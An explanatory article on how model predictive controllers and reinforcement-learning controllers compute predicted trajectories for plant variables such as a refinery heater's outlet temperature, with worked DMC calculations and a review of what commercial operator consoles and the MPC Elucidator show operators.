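# Predicted-trajectory displays for model predictive controllers and learned plant controllers

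## Predictive controllers, learned controllers and the predicted curve

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer uses a mathematical model of a plant to predict its behavior and picks the control moves that give the best predicted result. It makes only the first move, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their own version in 1973, according to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) cites that survey for a count of more than 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, mainly in oil refineries and petrochemical plants.

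A model predictive controller has to predict in order to act, so it computes a curve for each plant variable it controls, showing where the variable should go over the next hour or so, and another for the moves that should take it there. Some control-room consoles show these curves to the operator. Newer controllers trained by reinforcement learning may choose their moves without computing a curve, so an engineer who wants to show one has to produce it separately.

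### A fired heater

In a refinery's fired heater, for example, crude oil flows through tubes inside a firebox, where gas burners heat it on its way to a distillation column. The oil's outlet temperature is the controlled variable (CV), a measured quantity that the controller must hold at a target or within limits. The fuel gas flow is the manipulated variable (MV), a quantity that the controller may change.

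The temperature of the incoming oil also matters, but it depends on upstream equipment and nobody at the heater can set it. Engineers call such a quantity a disturbance variable (DV). If a thermometer measures it at the inlet, the controller can allow for a change before it affects the outlet. Other disturbances are not measured. If the energy content of the fuel gas falls, the first sign may be that the outlet temperature drifts from its prediction.

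Whether a quantity counts as an MV or a DV depends on what the controller is allowed to move. Liu and Sharma's *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes* uses a similar heater as a teaching example and treats the inlet temperature as a second MV.

In this illustrative example, the outlet is at 362 °C with a fuel flow of 2,000 m³/h, and every extra 20 m³/h eventually raises the outlet by 1 °C. A little under two-thirds of the rise occurs in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 75. The operator allows the outlet to range between 355 and 365 °C and the fuel between 1,800 and 2,200 m³/h. The temperatures are close to those in *Data-Driven Predictive Control Using Closed-Loop Data* (2023), which used a simulated furnace whose outlet had to follow a target switching between 362 and 364 °C. That furnace also had air flow as a second MV and stack-gas oxygen as a second CV, which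 is closer to how a real heater works.

### The layers of control

The MPC normally adjusts the fuel valve indirectly, through a lower layer of simple control loops. Each loop measures one quantity and adjusts one valve to hold that quantity at a setpoint. Most use the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. On the heater, one of these loops controls the fuel flow. The MPC sends it a new setpoint, say 2,010 m³/h, and the loop adjusts the valve until the flow matches.

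In the hierarchy that Qin and Badgwell draw for a typical plant, the simple loops act every second, the MPC every minute, an optimiser for the whole unit every hour, and one for the whole plant every day. A multivariable controller is useful because the variables interact. Extra fuel also changes the stack oxygen, and on a large unit one valve may disturb a dozen measurements. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, describes an MPC with 44 manipulated and disturbance variables and 64 CVs on the catalytic cracking unit at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia.

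An operator supervises all these layers. Liu and Sharma explain that the operator of an MPC mostly enters a low and a high limit for each CV, rather than the setpoint used in a simple loop, and the controller can choose any value in between. Some quantities, such as the acidity of a stream, still get a setpoint. The operator can also switch the MPC off, in which case the simple loops carry on and the operator enters the fuel setpoint by hand. Elnawawi and colleagues trace this arrangement to a culture in which plants give operators a great deal of autonomy. It also makes the plant safer, because the plant can run without the upper layer if that layer behaves erratically.

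### Predict, optimise, move, repeat

Once a minute, the heater's MPC reads the outlet temperature, the inlet temperature and the fuel flow. It uses these and its model to compute the free prediction, which is the path the outlet temperature would take if the fuel setpoint stayed where it is. This path is rarely flat, because fuel changes made half an hour ago are still affecting the outlet temperature.

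Next the controller searches for a sequence of future fuel changes, the move plan, that brings the outlet to its target without breaking limits or making large swings in fuel. The planned prediction is the path the outlet would follow under the whole plan. Both paths run to the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the controller predicts. Seborg and colleagues recommend a horizon long enough to contain the full effect of the last planned move. For a heater that takes 75 minutes to settle, with a plan of ten one-minute moves, that means about 85 minutes.

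The controller then sends the first of its ten planned moves to the fuel loop and discards the rest. A minute later it has a new measurement and plans again. If it kept to the old plan, it would ignore new measurements for another nine minutes, during which an unmeasured disturbance could push the outlet far from its target. A move plan on a display is therefore provisional, and the controller may revise every later move before making it.

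Industrial controllers usually split the optimisation into two stages. A steady-state optimiser decides where the plant should come to rest, and a dynamic stage plans the path there. The optimiser ignores time altogether. In the simplified form that Elnawawi and colleagues give, it minimises

Σᵢ cᵢ ΔMVᵢ, subject to ΔCVⱼ = Σᵢ kᵢⱼ ΔMVᵢ and the limits on every variable,

where cᵢ is the cost of moving the i-th MV by one unit and kᵢⱼ is the gain, the eventual change in the j-th CV for that unit. Because everything in the problem is linear, the answer lies at limits.

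Suppose hotter oil lets the column recover more valuable product, worth more than the extra fuel. The cost c is then negative, so the optimiser sets the steady-state target for the outlet at its upper limit of 365 °C. With a gain of 0.05 °C per m³/h, the extra 3 °C requires 60 m³/h more fuel, so the fuel target is 2,060 m³/h. The dynamic stage then calculates how fast to approach both targets, weighing the remaining error against the size of the moves.

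The optimiser treats MV limits as hard, because it can choose the MVs directly, and CV limits as soft. If no solution satisfies every limit, commercial packages drop the less important CV limits, in an order engineers set beforehand, until a solution exists.

A predicted temperature that climbs towards its limit and flattens there may be a sign of trouble, but with the two-stage design, the controller may equally be following its economic targets. Much of the financial benefit of MPC comes from running close to limits, so operators will see this shape often.

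### Controllers that learn their moves

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error, without labels for the correct move. The program tries a move, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its decision rule to raise the total reward over time. The goal is to find the rule with the highest expected value of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the heater, an engineer might set each minute's reward to the value of the product minus the cost of fuel, with a heavy penalty for every degree outside 355 to 365 °C.

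Training produces a policy, the rule that turns observations into moves. The heater's policy might take in the outlet temperature, its values over the last half hour, the inlet temperature and the fuel flow, and return a change in the fuel setpoint. The policy is often a neural network, and running it only requires evaluating one function. *DeepThermal* (2021), a paper on controlling combustion in power stations, presents this as the attraction of RL, because the strategy is found beforehand. It argues that the online optimisation MPC requires is often infeasible for large systems with random behaviour. This objection is weaker for the linear controllers described above, which solve their optimisation problem every minute on units with dozens of variables.

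Unlike a policy, a learned dynamics model predicts the plant's next state from its present state and a proposed move. Engineers fit it to plant records or simulator output. The models inside MPC usually come from data too. Engineers step the fuel up, record how the outlet responds and fit a curve, so the word "learned" does not sharply distinguish the two kinds of model.

Put a policy and a dynamics model together and the result is a rollout. The policy looks up a move for the present state, the model predicts the state one minute later, the policy gives a move for that predicted state, and so on. With π for the policy and f for the model, each step is

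aₜ = π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

Sixty repetitions produce an hour of predicted outlet temperatures and fuel moves, which look much like an MPC's curves on a screen. But each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so an early error can grow.

RL methods differ in whether they need a dynamics model during training. Model-free training improves the policy from recorded states, moves and rewards alone. Model-based training also fits or uses a dynamics model to generate simulated training data or to compare possible moves before making them. Developing a model-free controller may still involve a model, such as a simulator. *DeepThermal* notes that earlier work on real control tasks typically relied on an accurate simulator or built a virtual one from data. An engineer could use that same simulator for a rollout.

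For a display, the most important difference between MPC and a model-free policy is whether the prediction helped choose the move. MPC uses its prediction to choose the move. If the model overstates the effect of fuel, the controller makes too small a fuel move and draws a curve with the same error, so the curve still shows why the controller acted. A rollout shown beside a model-free policy plays no part in choosing the move, so it may be badly wrong when the policy's move is good, or look reassuring when the move is bad for the real heater.

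Explicit MPC falls between predictive and learned controllers. MathWorks' *What Is Model Predictive Control?* describes how engineers solve the optimisation in advance for every state and store the answers. The stored rule works like a policy, but the model behind it is known, so a curve from that model does explain the controller's move.

### What the operator needs to know

Operators need some explanation of the controller's moves, because correct moves can look wrong. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture of the sheet at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. Separate loops would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second off target. The MPC lets the first fall below target so that the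 second can come closer to its own, and an operator used to single loops may conclude that the controller has overreacted.

That operator may switch it off, perhaps for the rest of the shift. Forbes and colleagues write that other operators do the opposite, handing all responsibility to the MPC and blaming it for every problem in the process. Neither is acceptable, because operators are ultimately responsible for safe operation, as Ranjan and Kaisare write in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions*. As one remedy, Forbes and colleagues propose showing operators the predicted values, so that they can see where the MPC is taking the process. This advice from experienced practitioners seems sensible, but they do not test it.

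An operator uses the curve to judge whether and when a limit will be broken, whether the controller is already correcting the problem, and whether to step in. Suppose the heater outlet is steady at 362 °C and the incoming oil warms by 6 °C. With the fuel unchanged, the outlet will pass 365 °C in about ten minutes and end near 368 °C. The free prediction shows this rise. The planned prediction, which includes the coming cuts in fuel, levels off at 365 °C. An operator who sees both curves knows that the danger is ten minutes away and that the controller is already correcting the problem, and can leave the fuel alone.

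If the incoming oil warms by 15 °C, the controller can cut the fuel only to its lower limit of 1,800 m³/h. That lowers the outlet temperature by 10 °C, and the planned prediction settles at 367 °C. The controller can't bring the temperature down any further, so the operator has to do something it cannot, such as sending more oil through the tubes.

All of this depends on the curve being roughly right. Seborg and colleagues list early warning of problems as an advantage of MPC if the model is accurate, but they add that inaccurate predictions can make matters worse. They also point out that the controller applies its limits to the predicted temperature, since the future temperature can't be measured yet. The actual outlet temperature can therefore exceed 365 °C while the curve stays below it, and an operator who trusts the curve would wait when they needed to act.

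Anyone who builds or buys such a display faces two questions. The first is when an MPC's predicted curve misleads the person reading it. The second is whether a rollout can serve the same purpose for a learned controller as that curve does for an MPC. This matters because people typically still operate or supervise chemical plants, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) observes.

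## How a model predictive controller computes the curve

Shell's engineers called their method dynamic matrix control (DMC), and controllers derived from it include Aspen's DMC3, which Liu and Sharma describe. DMC is a good version to learn first because it computes every curve by multiplying and adding short lists of numbers, which a reader can check by hand.

The heater in this section is simpler than the refinery heater above. An extra 1% of fuel eventually raises its outlet temperature by 2 °C. Its time constant is 10 minutes, so 63% of the rise occurs in the first 10 minutes. The controller acts every 5 minutes. The outlet is steady at 100 °C, and the operator has just asked for 102 °C.

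### Step-response coefficients

DMC's model is the record of an experiment. Engineers raise the fuel by 1%, leave it there and note how far the outlet has risen at each sampling time. These rises are the step-response coefficients S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. This heater follows a simple formula,

Sᵢ = 2 (1 − e^(−5i/10)),

which gives 0.79, 1.26, 1.55 and 1.73 °C for the first four steps. Later coefficients approach 2.

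A plant's response doesn't have to follow a formula. Wade's *Model Predictive Control* (2004) points out that the method works just as well for an irregular response, because the controller stores every sample. This means storing a lot of numbers. Commercial packages use 30 to 120 for each pair of MV and CV, and the polymer reactor that Liu and Sharma use as a training exercise needs sixteen curves of 90 numbers each.

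The model is linear, so a move four times as large has four times the effect, and the effects of separate moves add up. Liu and Sharma work through a process with coefficients 1, 3, 4.3, 5 and 5. An MV rises by 1 unit at the start and falls by 2 units two steps later. The CV goes to 1, 3, 2.3, −1, −3.6 and −5. At the second step, the moves already made will take the CV well below where it began, but it is still rising quickly, so an operator who extended the recent trend by eye would get the direction wrong.

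### The free prediction

The same adding up produces the free prediction. Let k be the present step, Δu(k) the change in fuel at that step and N the number of coefficients, and measure the fuel u and the temperature y from their starting values. Seborg and colleagues, who call this curve the predicted unforced response, give its value j steps ahead as

y⁰(k+j) = Σᵢ Sᵢ Δu(k+j−i) + S_N u(k+j−N), with i running from j+1 to N−1.

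The controller weights each past move according to how old it will be at the future moment. Ten minutes from now, a fuel change made 10 minutes ago will be 20 minutes old, so the controller multiplies it by S₄. The last term covers moves old enough to have had their full effect.

A measured disturbance has its own list of coefficients, and the controller adds its effect in the same way. The controller normally has to assume that the disturbance will stay at its present value, so if the incoming oil is warming steadily, each new free prediction will end higher than the one before.

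In practice the controller stores the curve and updates it, which saves repeating the whole sum. Prett, Ramaker and Cutler (1982), in *Dynamic Matrix Control Method*, the original Shell patent, store it as a list of distances from the setpoint. After each move, their program adds the move's effect to every entry, corrects the list against the new measurement, drops the oldest entry and moves the rest forward by one. It fills the empty place at the end by extending a straight line through the previous two entries. Seborg and colleagues give an update formula that repeats the last value instead. The two methods give nearly the same curve if the horizon is longer than the plant's response. On a short horizon, the straight line makes the end of the curve slope and the repeated value makes it flat, so anyone building a display should find out which method the controller uses.

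### Correcting the curve with a measurement

Without feedback, the free prediction would slowly drift away from the plant. The usual remedy is bias correction:

ỹ(k+j) = ŷ(k+j) + [y(k) − ŷ(k)].

Here y(k) is the new measurement, ŷ(k) is the earlier prediction for this moment, and ỹ is the corrected curve. If the prediction was 101.10 °C and the thermometer reads 100.90 °C, every point on the curve moves down by 0.20 °C. This assumes that whatever caused the gap will persist unchanged, which introduces its own errors.

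Seborg and colleagues compare forecasts made 15 minutes ahead with and without the correction, for a simulated process with a gain of 5 and a time constant of 15 minutes. Early in the run, an unmeasured disturbance enters that eventually adds 0.75 to the output. Even with a perfect model, the uncorrected forecast never includes the disturbance and ends 0.75 too low. The corrected forecast also misses it at first, because the controller made those forecasts before the disturbance had any effect, but then approaches the real output. When the model is wrong, with a gain of 4 and a time constant of 20 minutes, the corrected forecast is again much closer. The correction works without identifying whether the model or a disturbance caused the gap.

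Aspen's controller makes this correction for every CV at the start of every cycle. In Liu and Sharma's account, it takes the curve from the previous cycle, adds the effect of the latest MV changes, computes the gap between prediction and measurement, and shifts the curve by that amount. Their example is a fired heater on a one-minute cycle. At 12:01 the outlet is below its predicted curve, so the controller slides the whole curve down until it passes through the measurement. At 12:02 it does the same with the new measurement. They write that this completely eliminates the deviation, but that is true only of the present moment, because the shape of the curve can still be wrong.

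Liu and Sharma define the prediction error as predicted minus measured, the reverse of the bracket above, so the sign of a plotted gap depends on which definition is used. They also describe two longer-term measures, the error accumulated since the controller last initialised its predictions and a smoothed average of the error's absolute value. If that average is about as large as the measurement noise, noise is probably the main cause of the error, but if it is larger, they suspect model-plant mismatch.

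### Choosing the moves

The controller next subtracts the corrected free prediction from the target at each of the P future steps. The differences, e₁ to e_P, are the changes that future moves must produce. Liu and Sharma draw this as a mirror image. If the free prediction ends half a degree above the target, the moves alone would need to take the outlet half a degree below it.

Usually no plan has exactly that effect, so the controller picks the one that comes closest by least squares. It minimises

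J = Σⱼ (eⱼ − effect of the plan at step j)² + r Σ (Δu)².

The second term is called move suppression. A larger r makes fuel changes more costly and so gives smaller moves. The solution is

ΔU = (SᵀS + rI)⁻¹ Sᵀ E⁰,

where ΔU lists the planned moves, E⁰ lists the errors and I is the identity matrix. S is the dynamic matrix that gives the method its name. It has a row for each predicted step and a column for each planned move, and every column is the step response, starting one row lower than the column before. For two moves on the heater, its rows are (0.79, 0), (1.26, 0.79), (1.55, 1.26) and (1.73, 1.55). Adding the plan's effect to the corrected free prediction gives the planned prediction:

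Ỹ = Ỹ⁰ + S ΔU.

When a plant has several CVs, the controller also needs weights to trade off, say, a one-degree error in outlet temperature against a half-percent error in stack oxygen.

Qin and Badgwell note that the original controller only has to compute the first move, because it never uses the later ones. Wade leaves them out for the same reason. A controller built this way can run for years without computing a planned prediction, so a display may have none to show.

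*Familiarization with Model Predictive Control*, a laboratory exercise for a training simulator, has the learner work through one control cycle by hand and check each stage against the simulator's predicted profile. At the last stage, the simulator adds the effect of the current move to the profile and ignores later moves. The finished profile is therefore the free prediction for the next cycle, and a reader who took it for the planned prediction would underestimate what the controller will do. A controller that enforces limits on future moves must solve for them all together, so it has a full plan to display.

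### The heater's first two moves

Take the simplest possible plan, with one move, four predicted steps and no suppression. The outlet is steady, so the free prediction is flat at 100 °C and every error is 2 °C. The least-squares formula shrinks to a fraction:

Δu = Σⱼ Sⱼeⱼ / Σⱼ Sⱼ² = 10.67 / 7.62 = +1.40%.

Multiplying the unrounded coefficients by 1.40 gives a planned prediction of 101.10, 101.77, 102.18 and 102.42 °C at 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes. If the fuel stayed at that level, the outlet would settle at 102.80 °C.

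Holding 102 °C takes only 1% more fuel, but the controller computes a 1.40% increase because it has a single move and can't first heat quickly and then ease off. The larger increase reduces the early shortfall but causes some overshoot later, and the calculation ignores anything beyond 20 minutes. The drawn curve ends nearly 0.4 °C below where the outlet would settle, so the operator should not read the last point as a steady-state value.

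Five minutes later the outlet is at 101.10 °C, as predicted, and the controller plans again. With the fuel held at +1.40%, the free prediction is now 101.77, 102.18, 102.42 and 102.57 °C. The errors are +0.23, −0.18, −0.42 and −0.57 °C, and the same formula gives a move of −0.22%.

| Time from the start | Plan drawn at the start (°C) | Plan drawn after 5 minutes (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 101.10 | 101.10 (measured) |
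| 10 minutes | 101.77 | 101.60 |
| 15 minutes | 102.18 | 101.90 |
| 20 minutes | 102.42 | 102.08 |
| 25 minutes | beyond the horizon | 102.19 |
| Eventually | 102.80 | 102.36 |

At the third step the controller takes off another 0.10%, and the outlet would settle at 102.16 °C. The plan changed even though the model is perfect, there is no disturbance and nobody has touched the target. It changed because the second calculation had a new move to use and included a point 25 minutes from the start. An operator who noticed the curve drop by 0.34 °C at the 20-minute mark might reasonably, but wrongly, suspect a disturbance.

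If the thermometer had read 100.90 °C instead, bias correction would have lowered the free prediction by 0.20 °C and the second move would have been −0.08%. On a screen, it is hard to tell a revision caused by new information from one caused by replanning alone. A display could distinguish the two by showing the prediction error next to the curve.

How much the plan changes depends on the settings. With two planned moves, the controller would add 2.54% of fuel and remove 1.54% five minutes later, which brings the outlet to 102 °C at the first step and keeps it there. If the model were perfect, the controller would make the second move as planned. Such a large swing in fuel would be unwelcome at most plants, so engineers use suppression. With one move and r = 2, the first move falls to 1.11% and the drawn curve ends at 101.92 °C. According to Liu and Sharma, DMC3 plans 8 to 14 moves for each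 MV, spread over about half the time the plant takes to settle. It also suppresses them, so operators can expect some revision in normal operation.

### Three futures for one heater

After five minutes, a screen could draw three different futures for this heater, all of them correct.

| What the screen draws | Where it leads | The operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Free prediction | 102.80 °C | Where will the outlet go if the controller makes no more moves? |
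| Planned prediction | 102.36 °C | Can the controller deal with this, and how soon? |
| Steady-state target | 102.00 °C | Where is the controller trying to take the plant? |

An operator about to switch the MPC off needs the free prediction, because the fuel will then stay at its last setpoint. To decide whether to help the controller, the operator also needs the planned prediction. The distance between the two curves is the change expected from the controller's planned moves. If both curves end beyond the same limit and almost coincide, the controller can do little more to bring the variable back within that limit.

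The steady-state target needs its own label. Seborg and colleagues explain that the optimiser starts from the value where the CV would settle if the MVs were unchanged, and calculates how far to move from there. It recalculates the target every cycle because the available MVs and relevant limits keep changing, so the target may jump even when nobody has entered anything. A higher-level optimiser may also supply an ideal value, which it updates less often and the plant may be unable to reach under present conditions. If a display showed this ideal value as the target, the controller would seem to be failing even when it was correctly moving the CV towards the steady-state target.

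Some controllers aim for a path to the target, known as a reference trajectory. A common form is

y_r(k+j) = αʲ y(k) + (1 − αʲ) y_sp,

where y_sp is the setpoint and α, between 0 and 1, sets the pace. With α = 0.6, the heater's path from 100 °C would be 100.80, 101.28, 101.57 and 101.74 °C. This looks like a forecast, but it contains no information about how the heater responds.

### Why the planned prediction ends at the target

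The simplest predictive controller in Seborg and colleagues considers only one future step, J, and makes the single move that puts the prediction on the setpoint at that step:

Δu = [y_sp − y⁰(k+J)] / S_J.

For the heater with J = 4, the move is 2 / 1.73 = +1.16%, and the drawn curve passes through the setpoint of 102.00 °C at 20 minutes. It would do so whatever the coefficients were, because the controller solves for the move that puts it there. If the real heater's gain is 1.5 °C per 1% of fuel instead of 2, the controller makes the same first move and draws the same curve, but the outlet reaches only 101.50 °C at 20 minutes.

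Longer plans behave similarly. A *Model Predictive Control* notebook from an online course in process dynamics computes a plan of ten moves over 20 steps. With a simple step in the MV, the squared distances between the predicted curve and the desired path add up to 3.51. With the optimised moves, they add up to 0.0009, and the curve runs through the desired path at the sampling times. Only the moves differ between the two cases, since the model and starting state are the same. The optimised moves swing back and forth, which is a good reason to draw the MV plan beneath the CV curve.

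A planned prediction that ends at the target is therefore weak evidence that the plant will get there. It shows the temperatures that the model predicts from the controller's planned moves. A curve that stops short of the target is more informative, because it means that a limit, heavy suppression or a short horizon kept the plan from reaching it. The free prediction relies on the same model, but the controller does not choose moves to bring that curve to the target.

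### Limits held as ranges

Under what Seborg and colleagues call range control, the controller uses limits in place of a setpoint, so the curve may have no single value to reach. Liu and Sharma explain that while the predicted CV and the MVs stay within their limits, the controller doesn't need to move anything unless the optimiser sets a different operating point. A flat move plan may simply mean that no move is needed.

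Limits also change the mathematics. The least-squares formula can't enforce them, so the controller uses a numerical method called quadratic programming. To keep the CV limits soft, it allows each one to give way by an amount s,

y_low − s ≤ ỹ ≤ y_high + s,

and adds a penalty on s to J. A planned prediction can then cross a limit slightly, because the controller has found that a small violation costs less than the moves that would prevent it.

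Some controllers also use a funnel, a permitted range that narrows towards the end of the horizon. The display should then draw the funnel, because otherwise the curve will appear to turn away from a limit while still far from it.

### Tank levels and other integrating variables

A tank level does not settle after a change in flow. If A is the tank's cross-section and h the level, then

A dh/dt = F_in − F_out.

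In a tank with a cross-section of 10 m², a surplus of 2 m³/h raises the level by 0.2 m every hour for as long as it lasts. Engineers call a variable that behaves like this level integrating, or a ramp. Liu and Sharma's other examples include the pressure in a hydroprocessing reactor, which keeps rising or falling if the supply of hydrogen doesn't match consumption.

An ordinary list of coefficients would never level off, so the controller stores the change per step, which does, and adds it to the previous prediction:

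ŷ(k+1) = ŷ(k) + Σᵢ Sᵢ Δu(k−i+1) + S_N u(k−N+1), with i running from 1 to N−1.

The free prediction becomes a sloping line. From 3 m, the tank described above would reach a 4 m limit in five hours, and the operator usually wants to know that time.

Plain bias correction is not valid here, as Seborg and colleagues warn. Suppose the tank has an unmeasured leak of 0.5 m³/h. After an hour the level is 0.05 m below its prediction. Shifting the predicted line down by 0.05 m corrects its height but not its slope, so the same gap opens again in the next hour. Commercial controllers use modified corrections, which for a leak like this must change the slope as well as the height.

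### State-space models and disturbance estimators

Many newer controllers replace the list of coefficients with a state-space model, which keeps a short summary of the plant's condition, the state x, and steps it forward:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), y(k) = C x(k).

For the small heater, the state is just the outlet's rise above 100 °C, and the model is x(k+1) = 0.61 x(k) + 0.79 u(k). It gives the same curves as before. Holding u constant produces the free prediction, and applying the planned moves produces the planned prediction. (Taking the moves from a policy would produce a rollout.)

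The state usually includes quantities that no instrument measures, so the controller has to estimate it. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which Qin and Badgwell write in two steps. The filter predicts the new state from the old one, and then corrects it by a fraction of the gap between the measured and predicted output:

x̂_new = x̂_pred + K [y − C x̂_pred].

The gain K depends on how much random variation engineers expect in the plant and in its instruments.

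An estimator can also treat a disturbance as part of the state, and engineers must decide where the disturbance enters. Suppose again that the outlet is 0.20 °C below its prediction. If a brief upset cooled the oil and has passed, the gap will shrink to 0.03 °C in 20 minutes. If something is offsetting the reading by a constant amount, the gap will stay at 0.20 °C, as bias correction assumes. If the fuel gas became poorer just after the last measurement, most of the effect is still to come, and the gap will grow to 0.47 °C in 20 minutes. The same reading can therefore lower the far end of the curve by anything from 0.03 to 0.47 °C, depending on where the engineers assumed the disturbance enters, and the operator never sees that assumption.

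Liu and Sharma describe how a component of DMC3 called the filter compares predictions with measurements, estimates the unmeasured disturbances, works out which way the CVs will go if the MVs stay constant, and passes its estimates to the optimiser. Anyone who wants to redraw the curve outside the controller needs those estimates as well as the model. Without them, the redrawn curve will differ from the one the controller used to choose its moves.

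## What commercial consoles show and how operators use it

A controller may compute every curve described above but show the operator only a few numbers. The display depends on the vendor, the version and the graphics built for the plant. Most of the public evidence is patents, a vendor's blog, a forum thread and papers by people who work with the products. Much of it is over ten years old, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration of the current version. The buyer should also find out whether each predicted value is a free prediction, a planned prediction or a steady-state target.

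### Honeywell: end points without a path

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces a console page for one CV, the temperature of a regenerator bed in a refinery. The page shows a measured value of 579.3, a predicted value of 579.36, a future value of 579.38 and a steady-state value of 581.36, with limits of 400 and 600. From these numbers, an operator can tell that the temperature should end about two degrees higher, well inside its limits, but not how quickly it will rise or whether it will overshoot.

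More than twenty other fields surround these numbers, and many of them, such as error weights and scaling factors, are settings for engineers. One field, labelled the unbiased model value, reads 379.35, which is 200 degrees below the measurement. The difference may be harmless, because the model predicts changes and bias correction removes a constant offset, but the page does not explain this, and an operator could easily take the difference for a fault.

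The slides do not identify the vendor, but the labels and the controller's three modes (on, off and warm) match Honeywell's. In the patent *Apparatus and method for visualization of control techniques*, Morrison, Shende and colleagues (2012) describe a later Honeywell design. Clicking on a variable opens a faceplate, a small window that shows the last measurement, the future value and the steady-state value, both as numbers and as bars against the limits. A larger table lists the same three values for every CV, and they write that it may be a standard page in Experion PKS, Honeywell's plant control system. Both the older page and the newer faceplate show the operator end points but not the path between them, although a patent isn't proof of what Honeywell shipped.

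Morrison and colleagues don't specify whether the future value includes moves that the controller has yet to make. Five minutes into the small heater's run, the free prediction, which excludes future moves, was 102.80 °C, and the planned prediction, which includes them, was 102.36 °C. If the upper limit were 102.5 °C, the bar would cross it only if it showed the free prediction.

On this faceplate, "predicted" is also a status, which means that the controller is using a prediction in place of a measurement. An operator who reads this status as a sign that all is well may overlook a failed instrument.

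Morrison and colleagues also wanted to make the controller easier to monitor during ordinary work. Operators usually had to leave their normal screens to look at it, so they missed information and lost confidence in the controller. Eventually they switched it off or set its limits so tightly that it did little good. The design therefore places an icon for each variable on the process drawing. A dashed halo marks a variable near its limit, and a solid halo marks one beyond it.

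### Emerson: a curve, and sometimes the moves

Emerson describes an operator faceplate for DeltaV PredictPro, one of its MPC packages, on its blog. Operators can use the faceplate to open the predicted trend, view the optimiser, and change modes and setpoints. Engineers create and test the controller in a separate environment. Lou Heavner, the Emerson consultant whose presentation the blog describes, typically adds buttons for the MPC display to the operator graphics himself, so how easily operators can reach the predicted trend depends partly on the engineer who set up the project.

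A console may show the predicted trend without the planned moves. In a thread on Emerson's user forum, *is it possible to display the control horizon in MPC operate Pro*, an engineer wanted to watch a controller on a real plant before turning it on, but the screen showed only the prediction for the target. Heavner, an Emerson consultant, replied that the move plan appears automatically in MPCPlus and is not available in MPCPro. A forum reply is weak evidence, but this one came from the vendor, and the engineer then saw the plan in MPCPlus.

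The engineer decided to tune the controller in MPCPlus, where the move plan is visible, and then copy the settings to MPCPro for the plant. The operators would run the plant without seeing the move plan.

Heavner also warned that the plan covers only part of the time to steady state, which can make the time scale confusing. On the refinery heater, with ten one-minute moves and an 85-minute horizon, the fuel line would stop after ten minutes while the temperature curve continued for another 75. The calculation assumes that the fuel stays at its last planned value for the rest of the horizon. A display could show this as a faint flat line so that operators don't think data is missing.

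### Aspen, and a comparison

Elnawawi and colleagues write that Aspen's DMCplus and Honeywell's RMPCT (now Profit Controller) often rely on static tables and message logs, which even experienced users find cumbersome. Aspen's DMC3 has the data for a planned prediction and a move plan, but that does not establish which of them its operator pages plot.

The table includes Yokogawa's Mirror Plant for comparison, although it is a simulator rather than an MPC.

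| Product | Predicted CV | Move plan | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell RMPCT and related designs | Future and steady-state values, as numbers or bars | Not on the faceplate | Operators |
| Emerson MPCPro | Curve | No | Operators |
| Emerson MPCPlus | Curve | Yes, for part of the time to steady state | Engineers, for tuning |
| Aspen DMCplus | Tables; curve unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Operators and engineers |
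| Yokogawa Mirror Plant | Curve from a simulator | No | Operators |

### The MPC Elucidator

The most thorough redesign of these screens began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people need to know and decide at each step of their work. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found in *The MPC elucidator* that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not support operators well in monitoring, diagnosing or adjusting an MPC. For example, an operator looking at the regenerator page who wanted to know what was raising the steady-state value would have to open a second page to see which MVs affect the temperature and a third to see whether those MVs were at their limits, remembering the numbers from each.

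The redesign in the MIT slides brings this information together. The patent *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same* describes a screen with the same kinds of gauges, overview and "what if" function. Three of the Elucidator paper's authors, Guerlain, Bullemer and Jamieson, also hold a related Honeywell patent, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* (2005), so the two designs are probably the same or close to it.

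The overview reduces each variable's recent history to one of seven small line shapes, such as flat, rising steadily or rising ever faster. When the plant is steady, every shape is flat, so any other shape stands out. Next to the overview, a matrix lists how each MV affects each CV. The older consoles also had a matrix, but according to the patent, process engineers used it often and operators generally did not. The new version adds a small gauge beside each variable's row or column, so the operator can see the limits and the relationships together.

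Selecting a variable opens a plot of its past and predicted values on the same screen. Bars along the top and bottom of the plot show how the operator's limits have changed over time. A larger gauge marks the present value against the range engineers allow and the narrower range the operator has set. It can also mark the future or steady-state value.

To change a limit, the operator drags a marker along the gauge and presses "What If". The controller then recalculates with the new limit and draws the resulting predictions. Nothing changes at the plant until the operator presses "Enter", and "Restore" brings back the old limits. On the refinery heater, an operator considering lowering the upper limit from 365 to 363 °C would see that the fuel target would fall from 2,060 to 2,020 m³/h and how every other CV would respond. This is probably the design's most useful feature, because the operator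 can use the curve to test a decision before making it.

The screen also logs limit changes and prompts the operator to give a reason for each. The log addresses a common problem that Elnawawi and colleagues call clamping. Someone tightens a limit because an instrument is faulty, the repair takes days or weeks, and nobody remembers to widen the limit afterwards. The controller then has one fewer variable to work with and may compensate in a costly way, such as by cutting the feed. A predicted curve would show the feed falling, but the operator would need the log to trace the cause to a limit tightened last month.

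The task analysis is good evidence of what was wrong with the old screens, but the case for the new one is weaker. Guerlain and colleagues present it as a design case study and argue that a better interface can improve people's understanding of the controller, rather than measuring whether operators notice problems sooner or make better decisions. Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that plants had not adopted the Elucidator as widely as expected, and found many of the original complaints still valid nearly two decades later.

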